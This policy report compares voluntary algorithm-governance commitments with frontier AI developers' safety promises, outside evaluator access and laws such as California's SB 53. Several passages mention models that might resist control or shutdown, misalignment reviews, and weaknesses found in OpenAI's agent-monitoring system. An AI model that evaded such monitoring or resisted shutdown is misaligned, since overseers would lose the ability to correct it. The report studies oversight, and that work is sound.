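A register entry can also be fairly full and still omit what matters. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool used in an unnamed Dutch municipality. Avola applies the written rules of welfare law to an applicant's data and recommends whether the person is eligible for benefits. A caseworker makes the final decision. The municipality classes the tool as high risk, and its register entry covers the data, the legal articles, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure.

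The researchers worked with four municipal staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. They drew a map of the system, mainly from the register entry, and asked six of the eight to mark what was missing or unclear.

| What the entry tells readers | What participants could not learn from it |
|---|---|
| Both a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment have taken place | Who took part, when, for which version of the software, and what they found |
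| The caseworker has the final say | Whether time pressure or supervision makes it hard to disagree with Avola |
| Citizens can complain to the municipality | How staff handle complaints in practice |
| Anyone can make a freedom of information request | Which department deals with it |

One of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Both staff members thought that even a better map of the system would miss the point, because their work starts from what happened to a person, and the map showed only one human contact, between citizen and caseworker.

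The municipality then let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment itself. They found no evidence of a rights violation. But the answer to the question about which error measures the municipality used was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Nobody could know the errors were marginal without counting them. Based on an interview with one staff member, the researchers attributed the missing measures to a lack of expertise or resources. They noted that the supplier may have tested the tool rigorously even though the form contained no record of it.

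According to municipal staff, the aldermen, who run the municipality, use risk assessments to decide whether to approve or reject a system before it goes live. This is when paperwork could most easily change conduct, but in Avola's case the aldermen would have had to decide without an error rate.

The study covers only one tool, and its scenarios, such as a caseworker accepting a recommendation based on outdated records, are hypothetical. The researchers did not look for applicants whom the municipality had wrongly refused, or test whether registering Avola had changed the tool. They showed that the municipality could answer "yes" to the question about assessment without knowing how often its tool was wrong.

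Outsiders can request the assessment under freedom of information law, but *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that two municipalities could not supply such documents within the legal time limit. One of them was Utrecht, which has developed its own impact assessment covering ethics as well as law. Its work may be careful but hard to retrieve.

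### The British evaluation of public trust

In March 2026 the UK's Government Digital Service analysed published transparency records to determine how well they increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithmic tools, rather than whether they change the tools. It described the exercise as a source of insights for future reporting but does not appear to have published the results. The OECD's April 2026 account of the standard reports none either.

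Analysing records can show whether they are clear and complete, but measuring trust requires asking people, preferably after showing a record to some of them and not to others. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, earlier research for the government, asked members of the public which measures would most increase their understanding and trust. They wanted information that was easy to understand and available to people without an internet connection. These guesses about what would increase trust are useful for designing a register, but they don't measure whether people came to trust the government.

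Even a good measurement of trust would be weak evidence of what agencies do. An accurate record of a badly designed tool ought to reduce trust in it. If trust rose while the tools stayed the same, the government's reputation would improve, but the people affected by the tools would be no better off.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The best evidence on whether a voluntary promise changes conduct comes from the US chemical industry, which had to report its conduct regardless of any promise. In October 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people a few years earlier, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. The association required all members to adopt ten principles and six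 codes containing more than 100 management practices.

The programme had a lot in common with an algorithm charter. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes covered what firms should do, not what they should achieve. A firm had to reduce its pollution continually, for example, but could choose by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

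Meetings, peer pressure and shared expertise could plausibly have helped members clean up faster than other firms. Membership could also have protected bad performers from criticism, which would have weakened their reasons to improve.

King and Lenox could test this because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been collecting reports of toxic emissions from individual facilities since 1987, whether or not their owners joined a voluntary program. They used data up to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each industry sector and year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

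Members were larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier than others in the same sector. This contradicts the usual suspicion that charters attract organisations that were already careful. Firms with poor records had the most to gain from belonging to a respectable programme.

King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In one model, members improved more slowly. In another, which compared each firm with itself over time, the programme had no statistically significant effect. The second result is weak evidence either way, because few firms joined or left during the period and reported changes in output were unreliable. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80.

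Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, repeated the exercise with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and a better way of accounting for which companies choose to join. A company joins as a whole, so a plant can end up in the programme for reasons unrelated to it. If Dow Chemical joined partly because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, its plant in Louisiana would become a member too. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants owned by non-members is a fairer test. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which is doubtful for some firms.

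On average, membership did not reduce plants' emissions per employee. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7–9% higher toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly a year of progress. The programme led a small group of plants to reduce pollution, but a much larger group increased it.

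In the raw figures, by contrast, pollution intensity fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000 and by 2.6% a year at others. The association could have accurately quoted these figures as evidence of success, even though they mix the programme's effect with every other difference between the plants. Members' plants tended to be dirtier, so they may have had more easy reductions available, and clean air rules required some plants to cut emissions regardless of the programme. Any count of systems that algorithm-charter signatories have changed is open to the same objection.

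### Adding outside certification

The industry replied in part that the programme had changed. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a representative cited a modernised management system and a new security programme with third-party verification, and said a recent world summit had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole had become cleaner, but credited public pressure and more efficient production.

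From 2005, members had to obtain independent certification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) noted that earlier research stopped at 2001 and so missed this requirement. Its introduction let researchers compare emissions before and after, subtracting the change among non-members from the change among members. To take invented figures, if members' emissions fell by 20% after 2005 and non-members' by 15%, the estimated effect of certification would be the 5-point difference. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

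*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

| Study | Facilities | Years | Effect on members, compared with non-members |
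|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | No faster improvement; slower in one model |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 2,735 | 1988–2001 | No reduction in pollution intensity; 7–9% higher air pollution in some versions |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | No discernible effect of certification on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | No significant effect of certification on accidents |

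The last two results do not prove that certification did nothing, because serious accidents are rare and even a real improvement might be hard to detect. But the codes may also explain these results. If they required procedures and never specified a level of emissions, a certifier could confirm that all the procedures were in place at a plant that polluted as much as before. Avola's municipality would probably pass that kind of inspection, since it had completed both of its assessments.

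Results for other environmental programmes are less uniform, and a review by the regulator, EPA (2016), describes the evidence as mixed. An early study of its 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut toxic emissions, found that participants cut them by more than non-participants, but by less than the programme's goal. Later studies cast doubt on that finding, which is a reason to be careful with early favourable results for any commitment.

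### Legal and informal requests to parish councils

Pollution researchers have to estimate statistically what members would have done if they had not joined. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the treatment at random. Worthy, John and Vannoni randomly assigned English parish councils, the lowest tier of local government, to receive either a freedom of information request or an informal request for information. Councils were more likely to respond to the freedom of information request.

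The letters were assigned to councils at random, so careful councils should have been about equally common in both groups, and the difference between the groups can be attributed to the legal request. This is better evidence that a legal duty adds something to a polite request than any comparison of countries provides. The experiment matches the choice between a publication statute and a charter quite well, since both concern whether a public body hands over information.

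The experiment is much less informative about whether agencies change their conduct. Answering a letter takes a clerk about an hour, while withdrawing a fraud detection system could make a department miss its savings target. Parish councils are also far smaller than the ministries and cities that run the most consequential algorithms. The experiment gives good reason to expect that a law would produce more documents, but it leaves open whether the systems they describe would be any different. Even legal requests often go unanswered for a while, as happened with the two Dutch municipalities that missed their deadline.

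### How far pollution resembles algorithms

Responsible Care is the closer analogy because researchers measured factory emissions, not what firms wrote about their factories. It still differs from public-sector algorithm commitments in several ways, and these differences do not all support the same conclusion.

Chemical firms had a financial reason to do as little as possible, since cleaning up could cost them money that their competitors didn't spend. Public agencies have no such competitors, and many officials care about fairness for its own sake, so a charter might work better for agencies. But an agency's minister may strongly want the system, and its users can't switch to another provider.

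The association also had an excuse for its leniency, since competition law often restricts the penalties that firms can impose on one another. A government faces no such obstacle with its own departments, so leaving out penalties is a choice. The evidence from Responsible Care therefore applies mainly to commitments as governments have usually designed them, with self-assessment and no sanctions, and less to a mandate that a central department enforces.

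The biggest difference is in measurement. A pound of a given chemical is the same at every plant, and less of it is better. Algorithms produce several kinds of error that can move in opposite directions. For example, a stricter fraud model may catch more fraud but also accuse more innocent people. No government collects error rates from all its agencies the way the EPA collected emissions data. If Responsible Care had relied on its members' own descriptions of their progress, nobody could have established that it was failing to reduce pollution, and it would probably still have looked like a success.

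### A study that could settle the question

The obvious remedy is to combine a staggered start with audits of the systems. The Dutch parliament has discussed making registration compulsory for high-impact algorithms, according to Bits of Freedom, but has not legislated. Suppose it did, and added a duty to publish an independently reviewed assessment with error rates. The study could then run as follows:

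1. Auditors compile a list of each municipality's systems from contracts and interviews, without relying on the register.
2. They test a random sample of those systems and record error rates, successful appeals and how often staff override the output.
3. A lottery decides which half of the municipalities must comply a year before the rest.
4. Just before the later deadline, auditors who don't know which group a municipality is in test the same systems again. They also record which systems the municipality has altered, restricted or stopped.
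5. Researchers compare the changes in the two groups.

The number of systems required depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that municipalities would alter or stop 5% of their systems in a year anyway, and that the new duty would double this to 10%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of systems needed in each group is about

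7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431.

Systems in the same municipality tend to share managers and suppliers, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated systems. With three systems per municipality and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample rises by a fifth, to about 517 systems or 172 municipalities in each group. The two groups together would need about 344 municipalities, slightly more than the 342 that the Dutch Algorithm Register lists, so auditors would have to test more than three systems in some of them. If the duty raised the share of altered systems to 20%, 29 municipalities in each group would be enough.

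The larger version would require auditing more than 1,000 systems twice, whereas the Netherlands Court of Audit's best-known examination covered nine. Only the smaller version seems affordable, but it would miss a modest effect. This may be acceptable, because a commitment that governments present as their main protection against harmful algorithms should have an effect large enough to detect.

A lottery is also politically difficult, because residents of the later group would wait a year for a protection that their neighbours already had. But governments already stagger their rules. The UK applied its publication mandate to the largest departments before their attached bodies. That order followed size and importance, and nobody audited the tools beforehand, so the delay produced no evidence of the mandate's effect. A lottery within each type of body would have been little worse for the public.

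An easier test may also be possible in Canada, where most systems from before 1 April 2020 do not need an impact assessment. Auditors could compare systems from the months just before and just after that date, since the two groups should be similar apart from the rule. But both groups would be small, and the pandemic was disrupting every department's plans at the time. A team could also have rushed a purchase to avoid the assessment, though few departments seem to have paid the directive that much attention.

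## Voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI developers

The companies that train the most capable AI models have made promises that resemble New Zealand's charter. They signed voluntarily, they mostly judge their own compliance, and the governments that collected the signatures set no penalty for breach. The four measures used for agencies (sign-up, publication, completeness and changed conduct) therefore apply to them too. The one difference in the public's favour is that two of the companies began letting outside evaluators examine unpublished material in late 2026.

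### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises in July 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All sixteen undertook to:

1. Test models themselves and with outside experts, a practice known as red-teaming, for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking.
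2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a picture or recording.
6. Publish each model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
7. Research societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy.
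8. Develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies agreed to start immediately and to continue until regulations covered the same issues. The promises apply only to new and more powerful models. The July text covered models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so a company some way behind the leaders could have ignored the promises. The September text instead compares a model with the company's own most advanced one.

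Some of the promises call for third-party oversight, as AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported, but the White House did not assign anyone to check whether companies kept them. Only the sixth promise requires a company to publish anything.

Sixteen companies made the second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an AI summit hosted by South Korea and the UK in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Each framework should state the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If a company cannot keep a model's risks below that level, it must not develop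 or deploy the model.

That last promise is the most demanding in either set, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their risk assessments.

| Set | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Both | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House only | Adobe, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
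| Seoul only | G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |

Calculating a sign-up rate would require a list of the companies that could have signed, and neither government drew one up. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which train leading Chinese models, are in neither group of signatories. Some signatories train few models of their own, so protecting model weights required as little of them as the algorithm charter required of New Zealand's Ministry for Women.

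### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the first set in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

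The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten scored between 13% and 53%. Apple came last, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
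| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score, for watermarking, is inflated by the 8 of 16 companies that received full marks because they made no models that produce pictures or sound. The other 8 still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

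The study reports both 17% and 23% for weight security because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The text gives Palantir no points for this promise, while the tables give it all three. Those three points, out of a possible 48, account for the difference. Weight security is the lowest-scoring promise with either figure.

On the individual indicators, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only 5 reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the dangers named in the red-teaming commitment, and only those two had arrangements to share non-public information with the US government.

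A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. A company may protect its model weights well but withhold the details because they could help thieves. Still, at least one company publicly met each of the three weight security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible. The scoring was generous in other cases. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

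The scores are also weak evidence of what the promises caused. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business fitted the promises better. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside organisations early versions of GPT-4 to test before launching it in March 2023. OpenAI later earned a point for external red-teaming, which it was already doing four months before it promised to.

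### Frameworks published by the Seoul deadline

Compliance with the Seoul promise is easier to count because the promise requires one document by one date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began a list of published frameworks on 8 February 2025. The list includes eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All eight were among the original sixteen Seoul signatories, so the list covers half of that group.

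The count of eight is a minimum. Naver published a framework in 2024 and Cohere published one at about the time of the Paris summit, which brings the total to 10 of the 16 original signatories, or 63%. Four more companies had joined by then, and two of them, Nvidia and Magic, have also published frameworks, so the total is at least 12 of 20, or 60%. Some signatories may have published since then without much notice, and laws in California and the EU now require some of the same paperwork from the largest developers.

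No government seems to be tracking whether developers keep these commitments. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not record which developers met the deadline. Officials last updated it on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, to add new signatories.

The deadline appears to have prompted five companies to publish safety frameworks. Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had almost nine months to do so, and all published in the first half of February 2025. It is hard to think of another reason why companies on two continents would publish in the same fortnight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, though Google DeepMind's was only a few days old. British and Canadian departments also rushed to publish just before their deadlines.

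However, the count treats all frameworks alike. xAI's was a draft that applied only to models the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would finish a revised version within three months, missed that deadline in May 2025, and published the final framework in August.

### Late and missing system cards

A system card (Google calls it a model card) is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. It is the main way in which companies keep the sixth White House promise. A publication rate for system cards has the same weakness as one for government registers, because each company decides which releases need one. Three cases from 2025 show how much this matters:

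| Company and model | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public release in late March, model card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Released in April without a system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Released in July, model card about six weeks later | None known |

Google's explanation resembles the American exemption for pilot programs, but the White House promises contain no such exemption, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's strongest model. OpenAI had a better argument, because the promises cover only models more powerful than earlier ones, and GPT-4.1 was probably not more powerful overall than the best model OpenAI already sold. An outsider could not easily check this, because the evidence would normally be in the missing system card.

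Anthropic has no comparable case of a missing card, but a document published on time can still be poor. In February 2026 it published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI might take over much of AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the section on that risk and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence. METR assessed accuracy and reasoning, the part of completeness that readers of government registers can almost never check.

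### Changes to the companies' own rules

Companies can revise their own safety frameworks, and the three with the oldest frameworks have each strengthened and weakened theirs.

| Company | Loosened or hedged | Tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025: narrowed the kinds of insider that its security must stop. February 2026: dropped its promise to pause training, whatever its rivals did, if safeguards fell behind | February 2026: added regular public risk reports |
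| OpenAI | April 2025: stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them | April 2025: required separate written reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025: described its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry | September 2025: added harmful manipulation, and models that might interfere with attempts to control or shut them down |

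All three make some of their promises depend on what rivals do. There is an argument for this, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, which would make nobody safer. But the purpose of writing a threshold in advance is to bind a company when stopping is hard. Rivals are nearly always still moving ahead then, so a rule that applies only if everyone else follows it may never take effect.

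Some revisions are honest corrections, as some of the American agencies' relabelling probably was, and their timing helps to identify them. Anthropic narrowed its security rule about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that required that level of security. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones. He argues that they need a much stronger justification when a release is pending, and that a company should sometimes keep a rule it now thinks is silly, even if that requires a real sacrifice.

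### Access for outside evaluators

At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Testing before release later became routine at some companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that surveys AI companies, that the US and UK institutes and three private evaluators had worked on its models, and that outside assessors had received both early versions of o3 and the final candidate. But OpenAI controlled what the public learned. Its 2025 contracts required evaluators to submit publications for its approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and the contract terms were confidential too.

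The terms were similar when METR assessed the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies provided their most capable models and a lot of private information, and then approved what METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A company could also withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

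In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and called on other developers to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge that month. Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement in October. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio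 and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. Under *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators published them, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

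| Evaluator | Host | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Ongoing risk assessments by six staff | METR decides, subject to required redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months, six staff, on whether models undermine human control | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, subject to redactions and delays |
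| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of internal alignment tests | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and thought the programme plausibly met the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. Transluce agreed about the pledge and, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

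Conversations with employees are a particular weakness. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

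Evaluators have secured the right to tell the public how restrictions affected their work. Government agencies would probably dislike their auditors having the same right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats it as an essential condition, and Transluce will publish which of its access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give its full findings, including those the public can't see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has formal authority over the company.

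### What the evaluators could publish

The first results from inside Anthropic show how useful this access is to the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

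Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company argues that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. That is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check it.

The public still learned something it could not have learned from Anthropic's public documents. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its confidential report to METR put the best estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. The public statement was defensible but left out most of this uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

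A company's formal right to veto a report doesn't reliably show how much of it readers will see. METR also reviewed another section of Anthropic's August report under older terms, which let the company veto or redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But that was a light review based only on the report itself, and the team with deeper access saw more that the company wanted to keep private.

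Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR acknowledges close social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR accepts free use of the models but no payment from Anthropic for the work, and it has raised commitments of around $71 million. It also published an unfavourable verdict on Anthropic's February report. The social ties may matter less than the revocable access, since an evaluator worried about losing access has a reason to soften its findings.

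Outside scrutiny is also uneven. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR's updates page listed seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and systems, three of OpenAI's and none devoted to Google or Meta. The page omits some of METR's work, and Google and Meta both took part in the joint exercise in early 2026. But a company that invites scrutiny will receive more published criticism than one that doesn't, and readers could mistake that for a worse record.

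### Changes to models and safeguards

The best evidence that a safety framework changed a product dates from 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against helping people make biological or chemical weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, and Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August after the model reached an early warning level. Each company had written a threshold, tested a model against it and then added protections. This sequence is seldom visible in the records of government agencies.

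The Seoul commitments explain little of this, since all three companies had frameworks before they signed. The companies might also have added the safeguards without any framework, because a model that helped someone build a weapon would have been a disaster for them. Adding a safeguard is much cheaper than giving up a model, and no company is known to have cancelled a model because of its White House or Seoul commitments.

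Outside reviewers have also changed how OpenAI tests its models. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI asked reviewers to examine its method for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with the models. It changed the method in response and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Almost no agency has provided documentation this good, although the review changed the test and not the models.

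In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and the research group Redwood Research, which ran the test together, found several new weaknesses. By November OpenAI had preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again, according to a company announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. The agreement is a good sign, but it does not show that OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses the first test found.

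## Frontier AI promises that became legal duties

A company that broke its White House or Seoul promises risked only bad publicity. California, New York and the European Union have since turned parts of those promises into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, notes that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but says a law is needed because not all developers report consistently or in enough detail.

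| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is bound | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds | Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
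| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework, on much the same terms | A summary of the training data; most other documents go only to regulators |
| Who checks | The state attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is higher |

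New York's law was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with California's and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. New York kept some differences. According to the governor's announcement, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

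European penalties are much larger than American ones. A hypothetical company with yearly sales of $20 billion would face a maximum of $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005% of sales, compared with a maximum of $600 million in the EU.

### What California requires

SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

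A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. A system card can serve as this report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

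A six-week delay like xAI's in publishing the Grok 4 model card would now violate the law if the model was large enough to be covered. Google's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release would be weaker but might still succeed, because the law excludes releases made primarily to develop or evaluate a model.

OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would depend on how much computing power the company used to train it and any earlier model it was built on. That is a clearer test than "frontier", but normally only the company knows the figure. The test also misses highly capable models trained more efficiently. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

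### Making a company's own rules enforceable

SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, but it does not set a level of safety. A developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty.

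Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before the model is released. If the developer then releases a model without that test and reports that the test took place, the attorney general could allege two violations, one for the missing test and one for the false report. If the developer had promised only to "consider" outside testing, the missing test might not be a violation, but the false report still would be.

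This makes a promise expensive to break but lets the company decide what to promise. Enforcement also depends on somebody finding the breach. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

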